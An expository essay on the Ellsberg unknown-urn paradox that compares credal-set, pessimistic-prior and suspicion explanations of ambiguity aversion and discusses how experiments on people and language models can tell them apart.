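# Does an AI system that avoids an unknown urn have a credal set or a suspicious prior?

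## What is the unknown-urn experiment, and what could avoidance mean?

The unknown-urn experiment is a choice problem from decision theory. An agent bets on the colour of a ball drawn from whichever of two urns it chooses. It knows the mix of colours in one urn but not in the other, and the prize is the same either way. Many people choose the known urn, and still choose it when the winning colour changes, although no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can make the known urn the better bet on both colours. Economists call this the Ellsberg paradox. They usually explain it by ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones that no fixed probability can account for.

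Researchers have recently offered AI systems the same bets, and avoiding the unknown urn again has several possible causes. The agent may have no single estimate of the mix and guard against the worst of several estimates. It may have one estimate but suspect that somebody stacked the urn against it. Or it may simply pick whichever option is described with numbers.

### Ellsberg's two tasks

The economist Frank Knight compared a man who knows the proportions of colours in an urn with a man who does not. Knight thought the second man, if he had to bet, would be forced to treat the colours as equally likely. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) later reported that people do not bet this way.

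Ellsberg's first task has two urns of 100 balls, all red or black. The known urn holds 50 of each, and the unknown urn may hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A bet pays $100 if its colour is drawn and nothing otherwise. Ellsberg first asked whether people would rather bet on red or black from the unknown urn, and then asked the same about the known urn. He also asked which urn they would choose for a bet on red, and which for a bet on black. He expected most people to be indifferent in the first two questions and to choose the known urn in the other two. A small minority chooses the unknown urn for both colours.

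The second task uses only one urn, which holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion unknown to the subject. The subject chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

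People commonly choose bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III. Bet I wins on 30 of the 90 balls and bet IV on 60, whatever the urn's exact mix. Bet II could win on anywhere from 0 to 60 balls, and bet III on anywhere from 30 to 90.

That answer violates the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1954. Under this principle, an outcome on which two bets pay the same should not affect the choice between them. Yellow pays nothing under both I and II, and $100 under both III and IV. Without yellow, both choices are between red and black, so someone who takes I should also take III. Savage had proved that anyone who obeys his full list of axioms acts as if they had assigned a numerical probability to every event. Many of Ellsberg's respondents did not act this way, and some, including Savage by Ellsberg's account, refused to change their answers after he showed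 them the conflict.

Ellsberg gathered these answers from colleagues and seminar audiences, with imaginary money and no controls. The answers showed that thoughtful people could persist in the pattern, but they were little evidence of how common it was.

### What a bet is worth

Under expected utility, the standard theory, an agent holds a sharp prior, one probability distribution over what might be the case. If *p* is the chance of winning on that prior and *u* measures how much the agent values money, a bet that pays $100 or nothing is worth

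*p* · *u*($100) + (1 − *p*) · *u*($0).

Suppose an agent values money in proportion to its amount, so that the bet is worth 100*p* dollars, and thinks all 101 possible mixes of the unknown urn are equally likely. The average mix has 50 red balls, so *p* is 0.5 and the bet on red is worth $50, the same as in the known urn. Not knowing the mix doesn't lower the bet's value, because the mixes with many red balls make up for the mixes with few.

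A credal set is a set of probability distributions, none of which the agent singles out as its belief. If the set contains every chance of red from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on red in the unknown urn has a range of expected payoffs from $40 to $60. Under the maxmin rule, the agent values each bet at its lowest expected payoff and picks the bet with the highest value. The chance of black also runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so the agent values a bet on either colour in the unknown urn at $40. A bet on either colour in the known urn has an expected payoff of $50, so the agent chooses the known urn whether the bet is on red or black.

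Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized this rule in 1989. *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games* (Dominiak and Duersch, 2015) quotes their explanation that the subject has too little information to form one prior, so considers several and judges a bet by its lowest expected utility among them. The set and the rule are separate assumptions. Levi (1986), in *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg*, held that assessments of expected utility may not reduce to a number, or even rank the options, so an agent with a credal set still needs a further principle to choose.

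Ellsberg's own rule was milder than maxmin. He scored each bet by a weighted average of its expected value on the agent's best estimate and the lowest expected value the agent considers reasonable. The more the agent trusts the estimate, the more weight it gets. He set the utility of $100 at 6, took one third for each colour as the best estimate, and gave that estimate a weight of one quarter. Bets I to IV then score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which gives the common answer. In Ellsberg's summary, people who follow this rule act as if the worst were somewhat likelier than they think it is, "without actually expecting the worst".

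The milder rule makes it harder to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices. Suppose an agent considers every mix from 0 to 100 red balls possible, but puts 80 per cent of the weight on a best estimate of one half and the rest on the worst case. It values the red bet at 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $0 = $40. The maxmin agent with the narrow set from 0.4 to 0.6 also values the bet at $40, so nobody could distinguish the two agents by their choices on these bets.

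How strongly an agent avoids the unknown urn is a separate question from whether it avoids it. One could ask what the agent would pay for each bet, but those prices depend on both its view of the urn and its attitude to risk. For example, two agents might both give the unknown bet a 0.4 chance of winning $100. One values money in proportion to its amount and would pay up to $50 for the known bet and $40 for the unknown one. The other is cautious, values money by its square root, and would pay at most $25 and $16. The gap is $10 for the first agent and $9 for the second, although they agree about the urn.

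The matching probability avoids this. It is the stated chance of winning at which the agent is indifferent between a known bet and the uncertain one. The prizes are the same in both bets, so *u*($100) and *u*($0) cancel and only the chances remain. Both agents in the example have a matching probability of 0.4. Ellsberg came close to this measure without naming it. He noted that many subjects still preferred the known urn when he lowered its share of red to 49 in 100, and that at some lower share their choices would switch. In his doctoral thesis, published four decades later as *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision* (2001), Ellsberg asks the reader for the proportion at which the two urns become equally attractive.

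### How many people avoid the unknown urn

Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, collected 40 experiments that used one of Ellsberg's two tasks and reported enough to calculate the share of subjects who were ambiguity averse. The mean share was 56.6 per cent and the median 58.5 per cent. The shares ranged from 8 to 93 per cent, so the details of the design must matter a good deal.

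The way an experiment treats ties affects how many people it classes as ambiguity averse. A person who thinks red and black equally likely in the unknown urn is indifferent between the urns, and if he must choose, he may as well choose the one whose contents he knows. An experiment without a check for this will class him as ambiguity averse although he has given up nothing. Some experimenters check by, for instance, paying a slightly larger prize on the unknown bet. Among studies that tested for a strict preference in some such way, Oechssler and Roomets found that an average of 51.2 per cent of subjects were ambiguity averse.

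Most of this work classifies people by one or two choices. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) revisits an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices. In each round, they divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay. They knew that one account had a one-third chance of paying, but knew only that the chances of the other two added up to two thirds. Subjects who disliked ambiguity could avoid it by putting equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts. The researchers compared two descriptions of each person. One was a single prior with equal odds on all three accounts, and the other was a formula from the maxmin family, which puts extra weight on whichever uncertain account would pay less.

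The single prior better described 44.8 per cent of subjects and the maxmin-type formula 42.9 per cent, and the extra weight on the worse account was usually small. The percentages compare approximate fit, since only 20 of the 154 subjects made choices perfectly consistent with maximising any utility function. The near-even split makes it hard to speak of a single human response to an unknown urn. The results also do not settle why subjects chose as they did, because a subject who suspected that the odds would favour whichever uncertain account he had neglected would satisfy the maxmin-type formula just as well as a subject with a credal set.

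### The condition that experiments break

Ellsberg anticipated this suspicion in his 1961 paper, where the subject wonders whether the experimenter "has rigged this urn". In his thesis, he asked readers to imagine that the person offering the bets knows no more than they do about the unknown urn or how its contents were chosen, so that the offers carry no information. He suggested that readers offer the bets to themselves.

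The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had pointed out to Ellsberg that merely being asked to choose between the urns may make a person suspicious of the one he has not checked. Ellsberg therefore asked people whether, after hearing that question, they would now rather bet on black than on red in the unknown urn. Many said they would still be indifferent, and he took this to show that suspicion was not affecting their choices. The test detects suspicion in someone who reads an offer on red as a sign that red balls are scarce, but not in someone who thinks the urn will be bad for whatever colour he picks, because that person gains nothing by switching.

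A thought experiment can simply stipulate Ellsberg's condition, but Dominiak and Duersch know of no laboratory study that fully meets it. Experimenters who fill the urn themselves plainly violate it. Using a random device to fill the urn may not be enough, since subjects can suppose that the person who chose the device, and who pays the winners, knows something about it. When Dominiak and Duersch varied what the urn filler stood to gain, people bet differently. The survey averages therefore probably include some people who distrusted the experimenter, but we can't tell from the surveys how many.

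### Four readings

A bet on red in the unknown urn can look worse than an even chance for four reasons:

1. Fixed pessimistic prior. The agent has a sharp prior on which balls of the paying colour are few, say 40 red balls in 100 on average, and this prior does not depend on the bet. The red bet is worth $40. The same agent should value a bet on black at $60 and take the unknown urn for it.
2. Suspicion. The agent has a sharp prior on which the chance of winning falls because of the bet it chooses or receives. It might see one chance in five that the urn filler has left out its colour altogether, and even odds otherwise. That gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so $40 again, and $40 for black too.
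3. Credal set. The agent considers chances from 0.4 to 0.6 and follows the maxmin rule, or something like it. Both colours come to $40.
4. Known-urn habit. The agent picks the option with stated odds by rule and compares no chances. A strict habit would have it take the known urn even with 10 red balls in 100.

A single choice of the known urn is consistent with every explanation on this list. A matching probability of 0.4 for red rules out only the strict form of the habit.

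A person chooses by pointing at an urn, and may win money as a result. A language model's choice can be measured in several ways. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) prompts the model for a short structured reply with fields for its choice, confidence, explanation and reasoning, and counts the entry in the choice field as its choice. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asks the model the question many times and measures the share of trials in which it names the known urn. A share of 70 per cent might reflect a mild preference, or no preference and a bias in how it guesses. The model does not ordinarily receive the $100, so the prize is hypothetical. An agent trained by reinforcement learning does receive a reward when it wins. Its choice is an action, and what we can infer from it depends on the urns the agent met in training and on who filled them.

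The readings matter because they call for different remedies. Suppose the unknown urn is the better bet and somebody wants the agent to take it. A suspicious agent needs a reason to trust whoever filled the urn. If that person fixes the mix before the agent names a colour, and the agent can verify this afterwards, it should stop worrying that the urn is stacked, even though it has learned nothing about the mix. An agent with a credal set would still have a range from 0.4 to 0.6, so it needs information about the mix. If enough draws from the urn narrow the range to between 0.48 and 0.52, its worst-case expected payoff rises from $40 to $48. This may take more draws than one would guess. When Ellsberg let people imagine a sample of one red and one black ball from the unknown urn, their choices hardly changed. An agent with a fixed pessimistic prior also needs evidence about the mix, though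 it will already take the unknown urn if the other colour pays. Neither trust nor information should change the choice of an agent that avoids the urn out of strict habit.

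## Can one fixed prior explain avoiding the unknown urn?

One fixed prior can explain it as long as only one colour ever pays. An agent whose fixed prior gives an expected 40 red balls in the unknown urn will pick the known urn whenever red pays, provided that it never sees a draw. Any prior that puts the chance of red below one half leads to the same choices. An experimenter who only ever pays for red could therefore collect thousands of choices without learning whether the agent has a fixed pessimistic prior or a credal set.

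Beliefs can also make an agent seem to prefer ambiguity. *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a person who would rather win $100 if the copper price rises by at least 0.01 per cent tomorrow than if a coin lands heads. This person may simply think such a rise is more likely than not.

### The colour swap

The experimenter learns more by switching the prize from red to black. An agent that expects 40 red balls must expect 60 black ones, so it now chooses the unknown urn. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about an agent that keeps its prior when the rewards for two colours of marble are swapped.

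The argument doesn't depend on the number 40. Let *r* be the agent's prior probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, so the probability of black is 1 − *r*.

1. The agent strictly prefers the known urn when red pays, so *r* is less than 0.5.
2. The agent strictly prefers the known urn when black pays, so 1 − *r* is less than 0.5.
3. Line 2 means that *r* is more than 0.5, which contradicts line 1.

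The agent's attitude to risk makes no difference, because both urns offer the same prize. The same reasoning, with the inequalities reversed, rules out a fixed prior for the minority who strictly prefer the unknown urn on both colours.

### Ties and the 49-ball urn

The word "strictly" matters in lines 1 and 2 because an agent with *r* at exactly 0.5 can pick the known urn every time without lowering its expected winnings. Paying slightly more on the unknown bet can break such ties, as can making the known bet slightly less likely to win.

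In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) filled a known urn with 49 white and 51 red balls, and an unknown urn with 100 balls that were each green or yellow. A subject could bet on white, green or yellow, but not on red, and won $10 if the experimenters' helper drew that colour. Because the subject could choose either green or yellow, one question covered both sides of the colour swap. Suppose a subject with a fixed prior bets on white.

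1. Yellow can look no better to her than white, so she gives yellow a chance of at most 0.49.
2. Every ball in the unknown urn is green or yellow, so she gives green a chance of at least 0.51.
3. White wins with a chance of 0.49, so green is strictly better than white, and she should not have bet on white.

Indifference can't explain choosing white, yet 26 of the 58 subjects who were given only the standard instructions and these three options chose it.

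The ban on betting on red is easy to overlook. If an experimenter kept one known urn with 49 red and 51 black balls and paid first for red and then for black, the known bet would win with a chance of 0.49 and then 0.51. An agent with *r* at 0.49 would be indifferent both times, so it could choose the known urn both times. Using 49 red balls instead of 50 would only have moved the value of *r* that produces a tie from 0.5 to 0.49. In a two-question version, the known urn must hold 49 balls of the winning colour for each question.

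The handicap has a small drawback, which is that the experimenter would miss ambiguity aversion so slight that few people would mind missing it. For example, an agent that follows the maxmin rule with a credal set from 0.495 to 0.505 values the unknown bet at a chance of 0.495, and so prefers it to a known chance of 0.49.

Noise is a bigger problem with language models, whose answers can change from one trial to the next. Suppose a model has a fixed prior but sometimes errs, and its errors depend only on how much better one urn is than the other, without favouring either urn. The more clearly the known urn is better when red pays, the more clearly it is worse when black pays. The model's rates of choosing the known urn on the two colours can then add up to at most 100 per cent. If it chooses the known urn in 70 per cent of trials when red pays, it should do so in no more than 30 per cent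 when black pays. A model that chooses it in 70 per cent of trials on both colours does not fit this description. It might still have a fixed prior if its errors favour the option with stated odds, which would be a weak form of the known-urn habit.

### Adding up the matching probabilities

The swap gives only a yes-or-no answer, but the experimenter can get a number by finding the matching probability for each colour. The agent compares the unknown bet with a list of known bets whose chances of winning rise from row to row, and the row where it switches to the known bet gives the matching probability.

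For an agent with a fixed prior, the matching probabilities are *r* for red and 1 − *r* for black, which add up to 1. With the prior in the example, they are 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that follows the maxmin rule with a credal set in which the chance of red runs from 0.4 to 0.6 has a matching probability of 0.4 for each color, and these add up to 0.8. The sum falls short of 1 by the width of the set, here 0.2, and this is true of any such set because the lowest chance of black is 1 minus the highest chance of red.

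The sum of the matching probabilities can also reveal a credal set in an agent that switches urns when the colours are swapped. Consider a maxmin agent whose credal set puts the chance of red between 0.2 and 0.4. It values the red bet at a chance of 0.2 and picks the known urn. The chance of black is between 0.6 and 0.8, so it values the black bet at 0.6 and picks the unknown urn. An agent with a fixed prior of 0.4 on red would make the same choices, but its matching probabilities would add up to 1, while the maxmin agent's add up to 0.8.

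### Belief hedges

With an urn, an experimenter can usually argue from symmetry that an agent without a preference about ambiguity should give each colour a chance of one half. There is no such symmetry for copper prices, but the experimenter can instead add the matching probabilities for an event and its complement. For such an agent, these should sum to one whatever chance it gives the event, so the experimenter doesn't need to know that chance.

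Baillon, Huang and their co-authors extended this idea from two events to three, and *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) worked out the general theory. A belief hedge is a collection of events chosen so that the agent's unknown beliefs cancel out. For example, exactly one of these three events must happen over the next half hour: a stock index falls by more than 0.2 per cent, rises by more than 0.2 per cent, or does neither. The experimenter finds the matching probability for each event and for each complement. On any single prior, the probabilities of the three events add up to 1, so their average is one third. Each event belongs to two complements, so the probabilities of the complements add up to 2 and their average is two thirds. These averages stay the same whether the agent thinks the three events equally likely or one of them almost certain.

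If *s* is the agent's average matching probability for the three events and *c* its average for the three complements, the two indices are

*b* = 1 − (*c* + *s*) and *a* = 1 − 3(*c* − *s*).

The indices *a* and *b* are both zero for an agent whose matching probabilities come from one prior. The index *b* measures ambiguity aversion as the average amount by which the agent's matching probabilities for an event and its complement sum to less than 1. The index *a* measures insensitivity, the failure to separate likely events from unlikely ones. An agent that treated every event as fifty-fifty would have *c* equal to *s*, and *a* would be 1.

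Suppose three agents start from the same best estimate, which gives the index a 0.5 chance of falling, 0.3 of staying about level and 0.2 of rising. The experimenter doesn't know these numbers and sees only the matching probabilities.

| Agent | Fall | Level | Rise | No fall | Not level | No rise | *b* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
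| Small credal set, maxmin rule | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Large credal set, milder rule | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The agent with the small set puts 80 per cent of the weight on the best estimate and allows any distribution for the other 20 per cent. The lowest chance of each event is then 0.8 times its best estimate. The agent's average matching probability is 0.267 for the events and 0.533 for the complements, so *b* = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and *a* = 1 − 3 × 0.267 = 0.2.

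The agent with the large set leaves half of the probability free, so the lowest chance of each event is half the agent's best estimate, and the highest is 0.5 above the lowest. The agent gives the lowest chance a weight of 0.7 and the highest a weight of 0.3, so its matching probability for a rise is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.25.

Both agents with credal sets have a *b* of 0.2, so an experimenter who looked only at events and their complements could not tell them apart, but they differ in the index *a*. For sets of this shape, *a* equals the share of the weight that the agent leaves free, and *b* equals that share multiplied by a measure of how far the agent leans towards the worst case. This interpretation of *a* does not hold if the agent has a set of some other shape or no set at all. A person who is in too much of a hurry to distinguish between the bets will also have a high *a*.

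The agent with the large set would rather bet on a rise than take a known chance of 0.2, although 0.2 is also its best estimate of the chance of a rise. People do something similar. Baillon and colleagues note in *Belief hedges* that people are strongly averse to ambiguity when an event is likely, less averse when it is moderately likely, and prefer ambiguity when it is unlikely. An experimenter who asked only about unlikely events might therefore conclude that people like ambiguity, while asking only about likely events would overstate how much they dislike it.

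A belief hedge is a collection of events that meets two conditions. Each possible outcome must belong to exactly half of the events, and the events that contain it must have the same total size as those that contain any other outcome, where size means the number of basic outcomes in an event. *Belief hedges* proves that both indices are zero for every agent with a single prior if and only if the collection meets these conditions. In the stock example, if the experimenter left out "no rise", the chances of the remaining five events would add up to 2 plus the chance of a rise, so the result would again depend on the agent's private belief. The paper recommends asking about each basic event and its complement when there are more than three basic events.

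### Bets on events that nobody controls

The stock index in the example comes from a real experiment. Baillon, Huang and their co-authors asked 104 students in Rotterdam to choose between winning €20 if the Amsterdam stock index moved in a certain way during the roughly 25-minute session and winning €20 with a stated chance. One choice per student counted for money. Sixty-two students had 25 seconds for each choice in the first of two parts, and the other 42 had no time limit.

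In the 2016 draft, students without a time limit had an average *b* of −0.07 in the first part, a slight preference for ambiguity that was only marginally significant. Time pressure did not change *b*, but it raised *a* from 0.15 to 0.34. The published version, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), also concludes that time pressure makes people less sensitive to likelihood but no more averse to ambiguity. Although the average *b* was near zero, some students were averse to ambiguity and others liked it. They tended to keep the same attitude in both parts, with correlations of 0.76 without time pressure and 0.89 in the group that had it. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* reports insensitivity beyond students too, and the people in that sample who were more insensitive were less likely to own stocks.

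The draft suggests that the students may have shown no ambiguity aversion on average because they could not suspect the experimenters of having manipulated the stock index. This is plausible, but the experiment had no group that bet on an ordinary unknown urn, so it can't show how much the absence of suspicion contributed. A stock index also differs from an urn in other ways, such as how familiar it is to the subjects.

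Even when the bets are on natural events, the experimenter still chooses the question, in this case the index, the half hour and the threshold of 0.2 per cent. A stranger might offer you €20 if the index falls. You might reason that he has seen some news and would not make the offer if a fall were likely, and you might reason the same way about an offer of €20 for a rise. Your matching probabilities for the two bets could then both be low, and an experimenter who added them up would find ambiguity aversion, even though you had one sharp prior throughout and nobody could manipulate the index.

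A belief hedge can reduce this problem if the subject knows from the start that she will face all six bets and that chance will decide which one pays. She then can't infer anything from being offered a particular bet. She may still learn something from the threshold, but what she learns applies equally to all six bets and cancels out like any other belief. If she doesn't know this in advance, each new question may change her mind about the odds.

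Paying for one bet at random can hide an agent's credal set, as *Randomize at your Own Risk* explains. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent's choice on red or its choice on black will count. If it chose the unknown urn both times, it has a one-half chance of winning whatever the mix. A maxmin agent that considers the two choices together would then have no reason to avoid the unknown urn. In *Belief hedges*, Baillon and colleagues think it more likely that people treat each choice in isolation. Kuzmics and his co-authors avoided the issue by paying each subject for a single choice.

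### When the chance depends on the paying colour

The colour swap rules out a fixed prior but not every sharp one. The contradiction depends on *r* being the same number in both lines, which holds only if the agent thinks the chance of red does not depend on which colour pays. Suppose instead that it gives red a chance of 0.4 when red pays and 0.6 when black pays. Line 1 then becomes 0.4 < 0.5. Line 2 becomes the same inequality, because the chance of black when black pays is also 0.4, so the two lines are consistent. The agent has one sharp prior over paying colours and mixes together, and it maximises expected utility. Its matching probabilities add up to 0.8, as they do for the maxmin agent with a set from 0.4 to 0.6.

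An experimenter who removes winning balls from the urn would create this kind of dependence, but it can also arise without cheating. A researcher may offer a language model a bet on red and a bet on black in separate conversations. The researcher thinks of both bets as being on the same urn, but the model has no reason to think that the two urns described to it have the same contents. It can consistently expect 40 red balls in one and 40 black balls in the other.

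A bet such as "You win $100 if the ball is red" names the winning colour, and in lotteries and casinos the prize usually goes with the less likely outcome. An agent that has learned this pattern might give a lower probability to whichever colour the prompt names as the winner. It would then make the same choices as a suspicious agent, even if it didn't suspect anyone of rigging the urn.

Researchers can address both problems by putting both bets in one prompt, stating that they concern the same urn, and adding that somebody filled it before anyone picked a paying colour. The single question that Kuzmics and colleagues used goes further by offering green and yellow side by side in the same words. Whatever the agent infers from the wording, its probabilities for green and yellow must still add up to 1, so at least one must exceed 0.49.

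A sharp prior can still explain avoiding the unknown urn if the agent believes that the draw is likely to go against whichever colour it picks. For example, it may give green a chance of 0.4 if it bets on green, and yellow a chance of 0.4 if it bets on yellow. Its best bet would then be white, at 0.49.

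## How does suspicion of the experimenter produce the same choices?

An agent may think that a colour becomes less likely once it has picked it. This may seem odd, because betting on a colour does nothing to the balls in an urn, but it makes more sense if another person is involved. Somebody who wants the agent to lose can rig the urn or the draw, and somebody who knows what is in the urn can choose which bets to offer. Several writers have used this to argue that avoiding the unknown urn is compatible with expected utility.

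### The urn filler as an opponent

The idea is almost as old as the paradox. Schneeweiss (1968), in *Spieltheoretische Analyse des Ellsberg-Paradoxons*, analyzed Ellsberg's experiments using game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The simplest such game is zero-sum, meaning the urn filler loses whatever the agent wins.

Dominiak and Duersch work out this game for a smaller version of Ellsberg's single urn. The urn holds 30 balls, of which 10 are red, and the filler decides how many of the other 20 are black and how many are yellow. The subject chooses between bets I and II and between bets III and IV. Each choice has its own draw, and a winning bet pays $1.

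Suppose the subject favours black both times by taking bets II and IV. She wins $1 on average if the urn holds 10 black balls, but a filler who expects these choices can leave out the black balls and cut her average to 67 cents. The filler can do the same to a subject who favours yellow by leaving out the yellow balls. The common pair, I and IV, wins $1 on average whatever the filler does. So does the rare pair, II and III, because every black ball helps bet II as much as it hurts bet III. But the two pairs differ in risk. Dominiak and Duersch show that I and IV is an equilibrium choice whatever the filler's attitude to risk, meaning that neither the subject nor the filler can do better given what the other does. The rare pair is an equilibrium choice only if the filler is neutral to risk. So the common answer to Ellsberg's questions is a good strategy against a hostile filler, and a subject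 who sees the two questions as one game doesn't violate expected utility by giving it.

Schneeweiss later proposed an explanation that needs no opponent. In *Resolving the Ellsberg Paradox by Assuming that People Evaluate Repetitive Sampling* (1999), he supposes that people have a sharp prior and dislike risk, but subconsciously evaluate one draw as if it were the average of many. Over many draws, a bet on the known urn wins almost exactly half the time, whereas a bet on the unknown urn could win at any rate. An agent that values money by its square root, thinks all mixes equally likely and evaluates one draw as the average of a long run has a matching probability of about 0.44 for either colour. Schneeweiss admits that this replaces one kind of irrationality with another, since the experimenter has told everyone there will be only one draw. Unlike a suspicious agent, this one would have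 no reason to care who filled the urn.

Bordley and Hazen (1991), in *SSB and Weighted Linear Utility As Expected Utility with Suspicion*, describe a "suspicious" agent that treats the prize attached to a state of the world as evidence about how probable that state is. They show that under reasonable circumstances it acts as though it followed one of two rival theories. One of these, weighted linear utility, gives each outcome a weight as well as a utility, and the weight can represent suspicion. Suppose an agent starts from even odds on red, but counts any state in which it would win $100 as only four fifths as likely, relative to the others, as it otherwise would. It then puts its chance of winning at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.44, whether it bets on red or black.

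The best-known version of this idea is the statistician Joseph Kadane's 1992 paper, *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation of the phenomena of Allais and Ellsberg*, which defends expected utility as a standard of rational choice. Kadane wasn't troubled by the many experiments in which people fall short of that standard, but Ellsberg claimed that the people who violated it in his examples were being reasonable. Kadane agreed that they might be, but argued that their choices can still fit expected utility. The theory uses the agent's own beliefs, and the agent may give some probability to the person offering the bets behaving strategically.

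The suspected chance of rigging need not be large. If the agent would otherwise be indifferent between the two urns, any suspicion that the unknown urn is rigged against it will make it choose the known one. In the experiment by Kuzmics and his co-authors, the known bet had a 0.49 chance of winning. An agent that otherwise gave the unknown bet an even chance would avoid it if it saw just over a 2 per cent chance that somebody would make that bet lose.

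### The offer as bad news

An agent can also have reason to avoid a bet when nobody has cheated. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, starts from the fact that a bet needs somebody on the other side, who may know more than the agent. He traces the point back to the founders of subjective probability, such as Frank Ramsey, who worried in the 1920s that proposing a bet to someone to measure his opinion might change that opinion.

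In one of Morris's examples, two people consider a bet at even money on whether a Republican will win an election. At first, the optimist puts the chance at 75 per cent and the pessimist puts it at 25 per cent. Each then sees a private signal between 0 and 1, and high signals are more common if the Republican is going to win. If the optimist sees a signal of 0.4, his estimate falls to 67 per cent, and the bet still looks good to him. But the bet goes ahead only if the pessimist accepts it too, and in equilibrium she accepts only when her own signal is 0.5 or lower. Such signals are three times as likely if the Republican is going to lose. Once the optimist allows for this, his estimate falls to 40 per cent and he declines.

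Morris shows that, with signals of this kind, the two will never bet unless one person's odds on a Republican win are more than four times the other's. If they start at 60 and 40 per cent, the ratio is 2.25, so they never bet, although each would accept an even-money bet if the other had no private information. More generally, an agent in this position will bet on an event at a low enough price, bet against it at a high enough price, and refuse both bets in between. An agent with a credal set does the same.

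Suspicion and a credal set lead to different choices in another of Morris's examples, in which each person's signal is either good or bad. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens, and a buyer who thought the event very likely then sees a bad signal. He will buy the ticket at 70 cents or 50 cents but refuse it at 60. At 70 cents the seller would sell whatever her signal was. At 60 cents she sells only if her signal was also bad, so the buyer learns that it was, and the discount isn't large enough to make up for it. An agent with a fixed credal set would never refuse a ticket because its price had fallen, since a lower price raises its worst-case payoff.

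Morris also offers an explanation of why people care about "knowing" a probability. He borrows the mathematician Émile Borel's definition of the true probability as the one that the best-informed people would agree on. We say that we know a coin's chance of landing heads because we think nobody knows better. If somebody invented a machine that measured the coin's bias to a hundred decimal places, Morris would no longer claim to know the chance, even if his estimate was still one half. On this definition, not knowing the odds always means that somebody could know something you don't, though that person may not be the one you are betting against.

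### When does the rigging happen?

Dominiak and Duersch read Kadane as saying that subjects suspect the experimenter of using a different procedure from the one he described. Morris's bettors don't suspect this. At least three different beliefs can therefore lead an agent to the same low estimate of its chance of winning, and these beliefs respond differently to changes in the experiment.

The agent may believe that the experimenter rigged the urn. If the experimenter plans to pay for red and so puts in few red balls, the agent is right to avoid a bet on red. But if the agent can choose either colour, at least one of them must have a chance of 0.5 or more, unless the agent thinks the experimenter has predicted its choice.

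The agent may instead believe that somebody will interfere once its bet is known. An assistant could swap the urn or peek during the draw. Being able to choose the colour then doesn't help the agent, because whichever colour it picks becomes less likely to be drawn.

The agent may instead believe that nobody has tampered with the urn but that the person offering the bet knows what is in it. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls, either 30 or 70 of them red with equal probability and the rest black, and the informed person offers a bet on the scarcer colour three times out of four. When she offers red, the agent's chance of winning is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4, and the same is true when she offers black. If she has to offer both colours every time, the agent learns nothing from the offer, and the chance of winning on either colour is 0.5.

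The table gives the chance of winning under each of these beliefs, starting from an even prior. In the last column, somebody seals the urn and ensures that the draw is honest before the experimenter offers a bet on one colour.

| Agent's belief | One colour offered | Free choice of colour | Urn sealed, then one colour offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filler stocked the urn against the paying colour | Below 0.5 | At least 0.5 for one colour | Below 0.5 |
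| Somebody will interfere after the bet | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 for both | 0.5 |
| The person offering the bet knows the mix | Below 0.5 | 0.5 for both | Below 0.5 |

Sealing the urn therefore reassures only an agent that fears later interference. To reassure all three agents, the experimenter would have to seal the urn first and then let each one choose the colour freely.

Morris accepts that hidden information can't explain Ellsberg's own version of the task, where the person can choose among all four bets, red or black from either urn, and so can't infer anything from the offer. He suggests that the many people who still avoid the unknown urn are misapplying a sensible rule of thumb, since in everyday life somebody who asks for odds at which you would bet either way is probably about to exploit you.

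### A model of the cheat

Of these beliefs, only a belief in interference after the bet lowers the chance of winning with either colour even when the agent can choose between them, so it is the natural one to compare with a credal set. Suppose the agent gives probability *e* to somebody making its bet lose, and otherwise trusts an even prior over the colours. If *e* is 0.1, a bet on red has a 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 chance of winning, and so does a bet on black. The agent therefore prefers the known urn for both colours, and its matching probabilities add up to 0.9, or 1 − *e* in general.

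A maxmin agent whose credal set runs from 0.45 to 0.55 has the same matching probabilities. This is no accident of the even prior or of bets with a single prize. In general, the suspicious agent values a bet at

(1 − *e*) × (expected payoff on the trusted prior) + *e* × (worst payoff).

Now consider an agent that isn't suspicious but has a credal set. The set contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − *e* to the trusted prior *P* and weight *e* to any distribution *Q*. We can find the lowest expected payoff over the set as follows.

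1. On any mixture in the set, the bet's expected payoff is (1 − *e*) times its expected payoff on *P*, plus *e* times its expected payoff on *Q*.
2. The part that comes from *P* is the same for every mixture, so only the choice of *Q* matters.
3. The bet's expected payoff on *Q* is lowest when *Q* puts all its weight on the outcome for which the bet pays least. It is then equal to the worst payoff.

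The lowest expected payoff is therefore (1 − *e*) times the expected payoff on *P* plus *e* times the worst payoff, which equals the suspicious agent's value. If the agents don't value money in proportion to its amount, the same steps work with utilities in place of payoffs.

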